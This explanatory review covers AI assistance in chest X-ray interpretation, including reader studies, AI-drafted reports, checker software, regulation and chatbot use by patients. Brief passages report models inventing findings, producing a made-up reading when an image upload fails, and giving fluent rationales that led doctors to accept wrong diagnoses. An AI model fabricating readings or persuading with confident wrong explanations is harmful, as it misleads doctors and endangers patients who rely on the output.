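Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of their ratings right after a wrong suggestion. The table has no ratings made without a suggestion, so some of each gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions may reflect help from the right ones.

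AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine judged eight chest X-rays. They received advice that the researchers labelled as coming from an AI or from a radiologist, with or without a mark on the image. The advice helped the non-experts. But the researchers also cite earlier work in which explanations made doctors rely more on AI advice about X-rays, even when the advice was wrong.

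*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) tested AI suggestions on chest X-rays from intensive care. Two medical students and six trainee radiologists reported on the same 35 films in three ways, at least two weeks apart. Their reports were compared with the majority view of six experts.

| Way of reporting | Agreement with the experts (kappa) | Seconds per film |
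|---|---|---|
| Own words | 0.58 | 88 |
| Empty template | 0.60 | 37 |
| Template filled in by a neural network | 0.71 | 25 |
| Neural network alone | 0.81 | not applicable |

The network's suggestions helped the readers, but on balance the readers' edits reduced the suggestions' agreement with the experts. Khoobi and colleagues see this as a sign that the readers viewed the suggestions critically, but being critical helps only if the changes are right. The network had an advantage, since it had trained on more than 120,000 films from the same hospital.

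Of the 63 seconds saved, 51 came from the template rather than the suggestions. Eye tracking showed no significant difference in how the readers looked at the film when the network had filled in the template, but a study of eight readers could easily miss a moderate change.

EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment in which radiologists read films faster with conventional software than without it, but not more accurately. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites another study of conventional software, covering 18,680 chest X-rays, in which average reading time fell from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. All of the time saved came from films that the software called normal.

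The benefit also varies between readers. In Khoobi and colleagues' study, the novices' accuracy improved most. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found "remarkable heterogeneity" in the effects of AI assistance on radiologists. Some doctors may therefore gain nothing or do worse even when average performance improves.

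### Persuasive explanations for right and wrong answers

In August 2026, Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital published an experiment on how doctors respond when a language model gives a fluent rationale for its suggested diagnosis. AuntMinnie reports that ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. The cases came from a Korean teaching series, according to RT Medical's company blog. Each reader first chose a diagnosis without help, then chose again after seeing a suggestion and rationale from one of two models, assigned at random.

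In one set-up, GPT-5 received clinical details and radiologists' written descriptions of the images, and 76% of its diagnoses were right. In the other, GPT-4o received the same clinical details and the images themselves, and 27% were right.

Song and colleagues reported their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and an odds ratio is the number by which those odds are multiplied when some factor is higher.

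| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Higher model confidence | Appropriate use of the advice | 3.82 |
| Greater reader expertise | Appropriate use of the advice | 2.06 |
| Better rationale | Rejecting a correct suggestion | 0.79 |
| Better rationale | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 1.71 |
| Greater reader expertise | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.54 |
| Higher reader confidence | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.80 |

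Suppose readers accept 40% of wrong suggestions, so the odds of acceptance are 40 to 60, or 0.67. A better rationale multiplies these odds by 1.71, to 1.14, which is a probability of 53%. Greater expertise multiplies the original odds by 0.54, to 0.36, which is a probability of 26%.

Better-written rationales made readers more likely to accept both correct and wrong suggestions, but the effect was larger for wrong ones. The odds ratio for acceptance was 1.71 for wrong advice and 1.27 for correct advice (calculated as 1/0.79 from the odds ratio for rejecting correct advice).

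One case involved a 50-year-old woman with a lump at the front of her chest. She had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer. Its rationale, rated 4 out of 5 for quality, described a well-defined nodule that spanned the pleura and the muscles between the ribs and enhanced strongly on CT. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

In another case, a 61-year-old man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a fungal infection. Three of five readers were wrong at first. The model's diagnosis was correct and its rationale scored 5 out of 5. All five readers then chose that diagnosis.

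The ratios don't prove that the writing itself changed the readers' minds. A wrong diagnosis that fits the images well is easier to defend than an absurd one, so good rationales may have come with more plausible mistakes. A stronger test would give readers the same wrong diagnosis with a good rationale and with a poor one. Similarly, readers may have made better decisions when the model was confident because its confident suggestions were more often right. Models are often confident when they are wrong, as the previous section described. Song and colleagues also found that the model's confidence mattered less to expert readers.

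Accuracy was 27% when GPT-4o was given the images and 76% when GPT-5 was given radiologists' descriptions of them. AuntMinnie's summary credits the descriptions for the increase, but GPT-5 might also have done better than GPT-4o with the images. Separating the effects of the model and the input would require testing GPT-5 on the images or GPT-4o on the descriptions. The 76% also doesn't measure how well GPT-5 reads images, because radiologists had already found the abnormality.

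In another experiment by Song's group, the readers described the images to the model themselves. This improved diagnostic accuracy, particularly among trainees, according to Omnicuris, a site for doctors' continuing education. OC Academy, another such site, adds that more expert readers wrote clearer descriptions, which led to more accurate suggestions from the model. Describing images to the model can help a doctor who has noticed a finding but can't explain it. It does little to catch a finding the doctor has missed, because the doctor would leave it out of the description.

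### Editing a draft report

In other experiments, the model writes a full or partial report and the doctor corrects it. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals to work with or without drafts from Janus-Pro-CXR, a small model for chest X-rays only. For each of 296 patients, one doctor from each group wrote a report, and a senior radiologist then finalised the reports.

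In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists reported on 50 chest X-rays with and without a model that suggested the next words as they typed. Acosta and colleagues tested draft reports with three readers and 20 chest CT scans. GPT-4 wrote these simulated drafts from the original reports and added one to three errors to half of them.

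| Study | Readers | Seconds without AI text | Seconds with AI text | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 20 junior radiologists | 147.6 | 120.6 | −18 |
| Pellegrini and colleagues | Radiologist 1 | 72.0 | 52.4 | −27 |
| Pellegrini and colleagues | Radiologist 2 | 142.6 | 126.7 | −11 |
| Pellegrini and colleagues | Radiologist 3 | 133.9 | 146.5 | +9 |
| Acosta and colleagues (CT, medians) | 3 readers | 573 | 435 | −24 |

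Radiologist 3 accepted 41% of the tool's suggestions, while the other two radiologists accepted 66% and 68%. Radiologist 3 still rated the tool 4 out of 5 for improving writing speed, so a doctor's impression of time saved may be wrong. Across all three, the time saving was 7.8%, which was not statistically significant.

Pellegrini and colleagues also report that the tool cut the time spent on complex reports by 18%, but they classed a report as complex if it had taken a long time to write without AI. Reports that happened to take unusually long the first time would tend to take less time on another attempt, even without help. The same effect would make the quick reports look slower with AI, and those did take 13% longer.

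The evidence on errors is weaker. In Acosta and colleagues' study, the final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 without, or about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. That difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers planted errors in the drafts but compared the total errors in the finished reports. Counting how many planted errors remained would have tested the readers' review more directly. Four of the study's seven authors work part-time for a radiology AI company.

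Bai and colleagues had five experienced radiologists grade the reports from 1 to 5. The average grade was 4.36 for reports written with drafts and 4.12 for those written without. But the doctors with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, compared with 36.1% for those without. Both groups reported on the same 296 patients, so the drafts seem to have led to about 48 more pneumonia diagnoses.

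Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior doctors the confidence to turn vague observations into definite diagnoses. That would be a benefit if the patients had pneumonia, but automation bias if they didn't. The study can't show which it was, because its reference was the finalised hospital reports rather than CT or laboratory tests. A senior radiologist had prepared those reports from the junior doctors' versions, so an error that began in an AI draft could have ended up in the reference. Readers in *CheXthought* also agreed less on pneumonia than on any other finding.

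Radiologists may accept more AI-drafted reports as they get used to them. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* covers a study of a drafting tool from the Korean company Kakao Brain, led by Eun Kyoung Hong of Mass General Brigham in Boston. During the experiment, reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts that radiologists found acceptable rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. The radiologists may have learned where the tool was reliable, or may have checked its drafts less carefully. The researchers said that greater comfort with approving unmodified drafts "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy" of the final reports.

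Asking doctors whether a model misled them is unlikely to show whether it did. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), expert radiologists wrote reports with the help of a model's full reasoning and then rated statements such as "The AI did not bias me toward incorrect conclusions". A radiologist who accepted a wrong conclusion without noticing would agree with that statement. The study does include useful corrections, such as catching a windpipe pushed to the right that a reader had overlooked.

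### How many errors get past the doctor

There is good evidence that doctors catch some errors when they review a model's draft. In Bai and colleagues' study, a majority of the five graders preferred the model's unedited report to a junior doctor's unassisted one in 30.4% of cases. This rose to 54.3% when a junior doctor had edited the model's draft, so the doctors seem to have improved the drafts.

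Doctors may be more suspicious of AI than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from AI rather than a person. But they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found, and final accuracy was lower when AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%).

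The doctors who most need help are often the least able to spot a model's mistakes, which is a reason not to rely on their review. Both the mammography experiment and Song and colleagues' study support this. Fluent text may make the problem worse, but *Augmentation or erosion* calls this a plausible concern and found no studies that tested it directly. Song and colleagues' study comes closer to testing it, but it compared better and worse rationales, not a suggestion with and without a rationale.

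The number of errors left depends on both the model and the doctor. Let $e$ be the share of drafts with a serious error, $a$ the share of those errors that the doctor accepts, and $b$ the share of good drafts to which the doctor adds a serious error. The share of final reports with a serious error is then

$$R = ea + (1-e)b.$$

*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) gives a realistic value for $e$. Radiologists found critical errors in 4.6% of reports by a model called MAIRA-X and in 3.0% of reports by radiologists. For 1,000 X-rays, that would be 46 drafts with critical errors, compared with 30 such reports if radiologists worked alone.

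Suppose a doctor accepts 40% of the faulty drafts and adds no new errors. About 18 serious errors remain, compared with 30 without the model. If better-written drafts raise the acceptance rate to 53%, as in the earlier example, about 25 remain. If a more expert reader accepts only 26%, about 12 remain. Above 65% acceptance, patients would be better off without the model. At the 80% acceptance seen in the tumour case, 37 errors would remain.

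Errors that the doctor introduces also matter, because most drafts are good. If the doctor accepts 40% of the faulty drafts and also adds errors to 1% of the good ones, the total number with errors rises from 18 to about 28, and nearly all of the benefit disappears.

The acceptance rates in this example are assumptions, and the odds ratios come from difficult teaching cases, so the results are only illustrative. The draft error rate also varies with the patients. According to a blog post by jryoungw, in *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, 20 Korean chest radiologists tried two drafting programs on films from their own hospitals. The programs were about 86% accurate in health screening but only 60% to 69% accurate in other settings, such as emergency departments and intensive care. If 35% of drafts contain an error and doctors accept 40% of those drafts, 140 of every 1,000 final reports will still contain an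 error. The radiologists agreed that drafts were appropriate only for screening, and only if a radiologist checked each one.

### Software that checks the report

Another safeguard is software that checks the finished report for errors. The simplest checkers read only the text, so they can catch contradictions and typing mistakes but not findings that the report leaves out. They also tend to raise many false alarms, because most reports have no errors.

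Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report*, tried to reduce these false alarms by running a language model in three passes over 1,000 reports, a quarter of them on X-rays. The number of reports needing human review fell from 192 to 88 without reducing the number of errors detected, and the estimated cost fell from $9.72 to $5.58.

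Finding an omission requires evidence from the film. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, describe a checker called RAD-LINTER that works in three steps:

1. An image classifier gives the film a score from 0 to 1 for each of nine findings.
2. A small language model receives the scores and the report, but not the film.
3. It flags a finding with a high score that the report omits, denies or only suggests, or a finding with a low score that the report says is present.

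In an earlier test of the checker, Cheng and colleagues inserted errors into reports, but a model could score well by reading the report alone, a weakness shared by many question sets in this field. They therefore built groups of four pairs by combining two real reports with two real sets of scores. For example, one report says "no atelectasis" and the other says that atelectasis is present, and each is paired once with a high atelectasis score and once with a low one. Two of the four pairs agree and two conflict, so a checker that uses only the report or only the scores can't get more than half of them right.

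RAD-LINTER classified 98.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that used keywords and rules for negation. It got all four pairs right in 94.4% of the groups, while the rule-based program did so in 56.5%. Without the extra training, the same language model scored about 50%.

These figures measure how well RAD-LINTER compares a report with the classifier's scores, not how well it finds medical errors. If the classifier and the report both miss a small pneumothorax, RAD-LINTER won't flag the omission, and it will flag a correct report when the classifier gives a healthy film a high score. A different classifier, in Lotfinia and colleagues' audit, had a balanced accuracy of only 66%, so such mistakes could be common.

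In a study at two hospitals, software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with their finished reports and flagged 5,289 (21.1%). An outside radiologist reviewed the flags and judged that 47 reports had missed something clinically relevant. The hospitals' own radiologists agreed on 35, so the outside radiologist reviewed about 150 flags for each confirmed miss. Of the 35 misses, 25 were lung nodules, six were pneumothoraces and four were consolidations.

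The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* explains that the software runs after the radiologist completes the report, to avoid interrupting their work. The radiologist therefore reaches a conclusion before seeing the software's, which removes the chance of automation bias in the first reading. The confirmed misses amount to only 0.1% of all the films, but the study could count only misses that the software had flagged, so it can't show how many findings both the radiologist and the software missed.

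## Use by hospitals and patients, and the rules that apply

At the end of 2026, hospitals and patients were using three kinds of AI to read chest X-rays, and each had a different legal status.

| Kind | What it produces | Who uses it | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection software | Marks or alerts for a fixed list of findings | Radiologists and emergency doctors | Many cleared products |
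| Drafting system | A full written report to edit | Radiologists | Research use; none authorised as of June 2026 |
| General chatbot | An answer to any question | Anyone with an account | Not approved for reading X-rays |

### Software that detects set findings

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely clears detection software. The consultancy Innolitics counted 86 AI devices of all kinds authorised in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 91 a year earlier (*Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, 2026). One of the year's clearances for chest X-rays was Qure.ai's qXR-Detect, which covers findings in the lungs, pleura, heart, bones and the central part of the chest (Hall, *FDA Clears Emerging AI-Powered CXR Software from Qure.ai*, 2026).

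*FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the FDA cleared a DeepHealth program in September. DeepHealth built the program on a foundation model, a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Many multimodal models are also built on foundation models, but this program only marks suspected abnormalities on the X-ray. A tester can check those marks one finding at a time, so the clearance is not evidence that the FDA has accepted free-text answers.

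Commercial programs for detecting pneumothorax have sensitivities of 63% to 90% and specificities of 98% to 100%, according to research cited in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025). Among 1,000 patients of whom 20 have a pneumothorax, a program at the lower end of both ranges would find about 13 and raise about 20 false alarms. Some of the 13 would already have a chest drain, so their doctors would already know about the pneumothorax. Many detection tools have failed in practice because radiologists spent too much time checking alerts, according to *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026).

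ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit and certified in Europe in 2022, reports some films without a radiologist. It issues a report only when it classifies a film as normal with high confidence, and leaves every other film to a radiologist. In 2023, Plesner and colleagues tested it on past films of 1,529 Danish patients. ChestLink would have reported 130 of them as normal, but 10 of those were abnormal, including one with a critical finding.

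ChestLink missed fewer than 1% of the abnormal films, whereas the radiologists' original reports missed more than a quarter. But it would have spared radiologists from reading only 8.5% of all the films, partly because 72% of these patients had an abnormality. It identified 28% of the normal films with enough confidence to report them without a radiologist. At a screening centre where 95% of films were normal, the same rate would spare radiologists about 27% of the films. The study was retrospective, so it can't show what happened to patients whose films no radiologist read.

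### Drafted reports at Northwestern Medicine

The largest published study of AI-drafted reports in ordinary hospital work comes from Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals based in Chicago. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues followed its radiologists from November 2023 to April 2024, while some of them used a model that Northwestern had built to draft reports.

The model has about 211 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It receives the new X-ray, one earlier X-ray for comparison, the reason for the examination and the name of the radiologist. A draft was typically ready in three seconds. Radiologists who wanted the draft selected a template in their usual reporting software and edited the text.

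The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using the model's draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they first used the model. About four in five were chest X-rays. Average reporting time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, though the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds. Reporting time did not change over the period in a control group of radiologists without the model, which makes it less likely that something else in the hospitals had sped up reporting.

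Saving 29.4 seconds per film adds up to about 98 hours across all the films, or about 12 eight-hour shifts. That matches the researchers' estimate that the work needed 67 shifts instead of 79, but not their other figure of just over 63 hours saved.

The study was not randomised, and radiologists could choose whether to use a draft. If they tended to use drafts on easier films, part of the time saved would be due to the easier films rather than the drafts. For a typical chest X-ray, their edits amounted to about three words for every ten in the draft.

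Using the drafts did not seem to reduce accuracy. Other radiologists graded 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no significant difference. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without. These checks could still miss a modest increase in serious errors, because corrections include only errors that someone noticed and the graded sample had only 200 chest X-rays per group. If 2% of reports contained a serious error, each group would have about four, and even a doubling could look like chance.

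The article names no funder. Eight of its 14 authors reported patents at some stage of the application process, and one had patents licensed to Northwestern Medicine.

### Alerts for an unexpected pneumothorax

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues also tested whether the drafts could be used to warn doctors about an emergency. A second program searched each draft for a pneumothorax that seemed to need urgent attention. It ignored small ones and those in patients who had just had chest surgery, because doctors would expect one after surgery. The program ran from February to April 2024 without sending its alerts to doctors.

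The program flagged 78 of 97,651 X-rays of all kinds, about one a day. The radiologist's final report confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of these, and 30 led to a call to the patient's doctors. The researchers searched the final reports and found 33 pneumothoraces that met their criteria for an alert. The program had flagged 24 of them (73%), but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be from about 56% to 85%. Radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain.

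The alerts were ready a median of 24 seconds after the examination, while radiologists' calls came after a median of 24.5 minutes. The delay was short in most cases, but one patient with a large pneumothorax went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. Another patient was in hospital with suspected pneumonia, and the team noticed the pneumothorax only when the patient's oxygen level dropped, 11 hours after the X-ray.

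These are the clearest published examples of how a drafting model might have helped individual patients, but an alert would have helped only if a doctor had read it, believed it and acted sooner.

### Drafting tools from companies

Several American companies are developing similar tools with the help of the FDA's breakthrough programme. A breakthrough designation gives a company regular contact with the agency and faster review, but not permission to sell the product. Palmer reports that the FDA had given the designation to nearly 1,300 products of all kinds by June 2026. According to Harrison.ai's own announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), only 16% of breakthrough devices have received authorisation. Some of the other 84% are still in development, so they have not all failed.

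Three designations in 2026 went to systems that draft radiology reports:

- Cognita CXR, in March. Its maker belongs to Radiology Partners, a large American radiology practice. In the maker's internal tests, radiologists became 18% more efficient and detected certain findings 16% to 65% better, according to AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*.
- First Read, in June. Aidoc (2026) designed it to write preliminary text about chest X-rays. The company plans to cover more than 100 findings, according to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, but the designation applies to four life-threatening ones.
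- Harrison.ai's drafting software, in late November. In the company's pilot study, drafts cut reporting time by 49%. In another internal test, the drafts mentioned an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist had missed when working alone.

All these figures come from the companies. The 63% doesn't show how many misses a radiologist would have corrected after reading the draft, or how many false findings the drafts contained. Harrison.ai's 49% is much larger than the time savings in live use, which were 15.5% at Northwestern and 18% in the Chinese hospitals studied by Bai and colleagues. Results from live use are a safer guide because a pilot study may involve keen readers and selected films.

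Such tools may already have drafted X-ray reports for American patients. Palmer reports that Radiology Partners' practices and Aidoc's customers use them in research studies approved by ethics boards. In June 2026, Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut planned to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units. A radiologist reviews the drafts. The studies could still benefit from independent evaluation, because a company that owns both a practice and the tool has an interest in good results.

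### Why a whole report is hard to validate

A company seeking clearance for a pneumothorax detector can test it on a few hundred X-rays with and without a pneumothorax. But an AI-drafted report could mention thousands of findings, with their position, size and severity, and whether they have changed since the last X-ray. Louis Blankemeier, Cognita's chief executive, told Palmer that testing every possible finding would be infeasible.

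False findings also accumulate. Suppose a draft can report 100 findings, and falsely reports each of them in 1% of the patients who don't have it. If the errors are independent, the share of normal films whose draft contains no false finding is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% per finding, 90% of healthy patients would get a draft without errors. At a rate of 1%, most would get a draft with at least one error, even though the equivalent specificity of 99% would be excellent for a single detector. Radiologists would have to delete those errors, which takes time and is easy to get wrong.

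Eun Kyoung Hong, who led the study of Kakao Brain's drafting tool described in the previous section, has evaluated more than ten drafting models. She told Palmer that the models varied widely but were generally weak at measuring and precisely locating findings, and that some still invented findings. Her assessment agrees with the CheXpercept results, in which general models detected findings well but described their extent poorly.

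Radiologists also disagree about what makes a report acceptable. In the 2025 Healthcare AI Challenge, 113 participants judged reports on 117 cases. They rated drafts by an earlier Harrison.ai model as clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations, and radiologists' reports in 79.6%, according to Mall and colleagues. A fair test of a model's drafts therefore compares them with radiologists' reports, which were themselves rated unacceptable in about a fifth of evaluations. In a South Korean study with a more favourable result, seven chest radiologists found drafts by a model called KARA-CXR about as acceptable as radiologists' reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*.

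### Patients and doctors who upload X-rays to chatbots

General chatbots reach far more people than either kind of hospital software. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. That figure covers everything from diets to drug doses, and it isn't clear how many of those people attach an X-ray. The Decoder reported in August 2026 that more and more people were uploading X-rays and MRI scans, but gave no numbers. Little reliable evidence exists on how many doctors upload such images to chatbots. Haupt and colleagues cited easy access to these models and the risk of unsanctioned use as reasons for testing them.

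A patient may see an X-ray report online days before an appointment and ask an AI model what "atelectasis" means. To explain a term or suggest questions for the doctor, the model draws on its knowledge of text, which is usually good. Interpreting the X-ray itself is much harder, but patients can make both kinds of request in the same chat window.

Published tests may overstate how well chatbots read X-rays that patients upload. Researchers usually send the original image at a good resolution, while a patient may photograph a screen at an angle. If the upload fails, some models still produce a made-up reading. Mistakes are also hard for patients to notice, since even doctors often accept wrong advice from a model.

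There are few documented cases in which a chatbot's reading of a chest X-ray clearly harmed or helped a patient. The small number is weak evidence of safety because such harm would be hard to detect. If a chatbot misses a small pneumothorax and the patient stays at home, the patient may recover or may arrive at hospital sicker the next day. To the doctor, the sicker patient then looks like an ordinary late diagnosis, unless the patient mentions the chatbot. The conversation is in the patient's private account, and the company may have replaced the model by the time anyone tries to reproduce the answer.

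A chatbot's false alarm can show up in medical records as an unnecessary CT scan requested by a worried patient, but the record would probably give the reason as "patient concern". The chatbot's role is just as easy to miss when it helps, because someone who goes to the emergency department because of a chatbot's answer may report only chest pain on arrival.

Medical devices have a reporting system for such events. In March 2026, the FDA launched a single platform for analysing reports of harm across all the products it regulates, AuntMinnie reported. The maker of a general chatbot that the FDA does not regulate as a device has no comparable duty to report harm. Measuring harm would require a different kind of study, such as one in which researchers ask every patient in an emergency department whether they had consulted a chatbot, then compare the chatbot's answer with the diagnosis.

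Even for approved products, a lack of incident reports is weak evidence of safety. Harrison.ai says it has processed more than 16 million examinations with no serious incidents reported, but routine reporting would probably miss most cases in which a program and a radiologist both overlooked a finding.

### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, the main steps are as follows:

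1. Under federal law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA can infer that intention from labels, advertising and statements by the company's representatives.
2. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. A program that a company sells for finding pneumothorax on X-rays is therefore a device, even if a doctor checks every result.
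3. The maker chooses a route to market. Most use a 510(k) notification, which must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low to moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. Of the 86 AI devices that Innolitics counted, 84 used the 510(k) route and two used De Novo.
4. The maker submits evidence. For software that helps readers detect abnormalities, the FDA asks for tests of the software alone and for evidence that readers do better with it.

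The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes, which lets a company update its software in agreed ways without a new application. Qure.ai's clearance includes such a plan. These plans suit a detector that improves at the same task better than a general chatbot, because an update to a chatbot can change its answers to every kind of question.

An industry petition asks the FDA to exempt some radiology AI from premarket notification, arguing that makers limit what they offer American hospitals because the process is burdensome, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. The American College of Radiology sent the FDA its own requests about the petition, and in March 2026 AuntMinnie expected a decision soon.

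The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also considers a product's intended purpose, as stated in the maker's labels, instructions and promotional material. Software that provides information for diagnosis is in at least class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before the maker can sell it. The maker must also have a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence after launch.

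The EU AI Act also imposes duties on makers of high-risk AI systems. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. Makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. For medical devices, these duties were originally set to start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to 2 August 2028 because the technical standards were late. The proposal does not affect the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies.

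### Approval for models that write free text

In June 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approved M4CXR, a model that writes free text about chest X-rays, as a class 3 device, according to Kim (2026) in the business newspaper Edaily. M4CXR, made by the company Deepnoid, drafts preliminary reports covering 41 types of normal and abnormal findings. The approval allows the software to help with interpretation but not to replace a radiologist.

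In January 2025 the ministry published what it called the world's first guideline for approving medical devices based on generative AI, described in Shin & Kim's *식약처, 세계 최초 생성형 인공지능 의료기기 허가·심사 가이드라인 발표* (2025). The guideline sets separate criteria for products that contain a medical foundation model and those that use one without containing it. It focuses on how to assess safety and effectiveness when a model may have biased data or give inaccurate answers.

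Korean specialists have been more cautious. In the survey that jryoungw describes, 20 chest radiologists supported drafts only for health screening. The survey was for a 2025 position statement by the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology. The radiologists had tested two other programs, so the statement does not evaluate M4CXR.

In the United States, the FDA had authorised no system that drafts reports from images by June 2026, according to Palmer, and in late November Harrison.ai's system was still limited to research use. Reuter reports that the FDA had not set out a framework for generative AI, though it had cleared UpDoc, a device for patients that uses a language model. So the FDA does not rule out language models as such, but it still has to decide what evidence would be enough to authorise a system whose reports can mention almost anything.

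### General models that disclaim medical use

The law depends on intended use, so two programs with the same abilities can be regulated differently. A model sold for detecting pneumothorax needs approval, but a general assistant whose terms exclude diagnosis may answer the same question about the same X-ray without approval, even though the patient sees a fluent answer in both cases.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its products to give tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. In January 2026 the company introduced ChatGPT Health, which can use people's medical records, and said it was not for diagnosis or treatment. Yet researchers who send ChatGPT a chest X-ray and ask for a diagnosis usually get one.

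Companies' public statements can encourage medical use even when their terms of service disclaim it. In October 2024 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, invited people on social media to submit X-rays and other medical images to the chatbot for analysis. American regulators can consider such statements when they judge a product's intended use, so a disclaimer does not necessarily determine their decision.

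Regulators have reasons not to treat every general model as a medical device. A model that can discuss any image can discuss an X-ray, just as a search engine can return pages about cancer. Testing it for every medical use would be impractical, and banning all health questions would remove useful explanations along with unsafe diagnoses. The EU AI Act separately requires providers of general models to meet duties such as producing technical documentation, but it does not require them to prove that a model can read an X-ray.

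The companies have more control over the gap than this argument implies, because they can train a model to decline some requests. Claude refused to review some of the films in Güzel and colleagues' test of tubes and lines. A model could explain the words in a written report but decline to diagnose from the film, or refuse to reassure anyone with chest pain. But refusals can leave patients without help if they have no doctor to ask.

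A hospital that builds its own diagnostic tool on a general model cannot rely on the original company's disclaimer, because whoever offers the new product for diagnosis takes on responsibility for its medical purpose. A doctor who pastes an X-ray into a chatbot is harder to regulate, because the FDA regulates products rather than the practice of medicine. Hospitals can restrict this through their own rules, which also matter for privacy because an X-ray and its caption may identify the patient.

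### The shortage of radiologists

The strongest argument for using these models more widely is that many patients wait too long for a radiologist or have none. Bai and colleagues cite figures showing that low-income countries have 1.9 radiologists per million people, compared with 97.9 in high-income countries.

Rich countries are short of radiologists too. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the United Kingdom has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a shortfall of nearly 2,300, Mall and colleagues report. Demand for imaging there grew by 8% in 2024, while the workforce grew by 4.7%. The College expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030 if these trends continue. In the United States, according to research cited in Harrison.ai's announcement, the wait for outpatient scan results roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024 under Medicare, the public insurance programme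 mainly for older people.

Samir Abboud, chief of emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine and a co-author of its study, sees the shortage of radiologists as a bigger concern than accuracy. "The problem is that we don't have enough radiologists to read the studies," he says in Becker's Hospital Review's *How Northwestern Medicine spends 100 times less on AI*. A hospital can install software much sooner than it can add radiologists, who take years to train.

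AI-drafted reports would make up for only part of Britain's shortage of radiologists. The current workforce covers 68% of the need. At Northwestern, drafts cut the time spent on X-ray reports by 15.5%. If X-ray reports took up a fifth of British radiologists' time, the same saving would raise coverage to about 70%. Radiologists also read CT and MRI scans, perform procedures and advise other doctors. If drafts cut the time for all of their work by 15.5%, coverage would rise to about 80%.

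AI models could help most where there is no radiologist. Janus-Pro-CXR, the model tested by Bai and colleagues, can analyse an X-ray in one to two seconds on a laptop with an ordinary graphics card, so a rural clinic could in principle run it. But a senior radiologist finalised every report in their trial, so the trial did not test what happens when a nurse or general doctor has to act on the model's draft alone.

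Since 2021, World Health Organization recommendations have allowed detection software to replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. The task suits software because it concerns one disease, and a laboratory test can confirm or reject the result before treatment. When a chatbot is asked "What is wrong with this patient?", the answer could involve many diseases, and no single laboratory test could check every possible answer.

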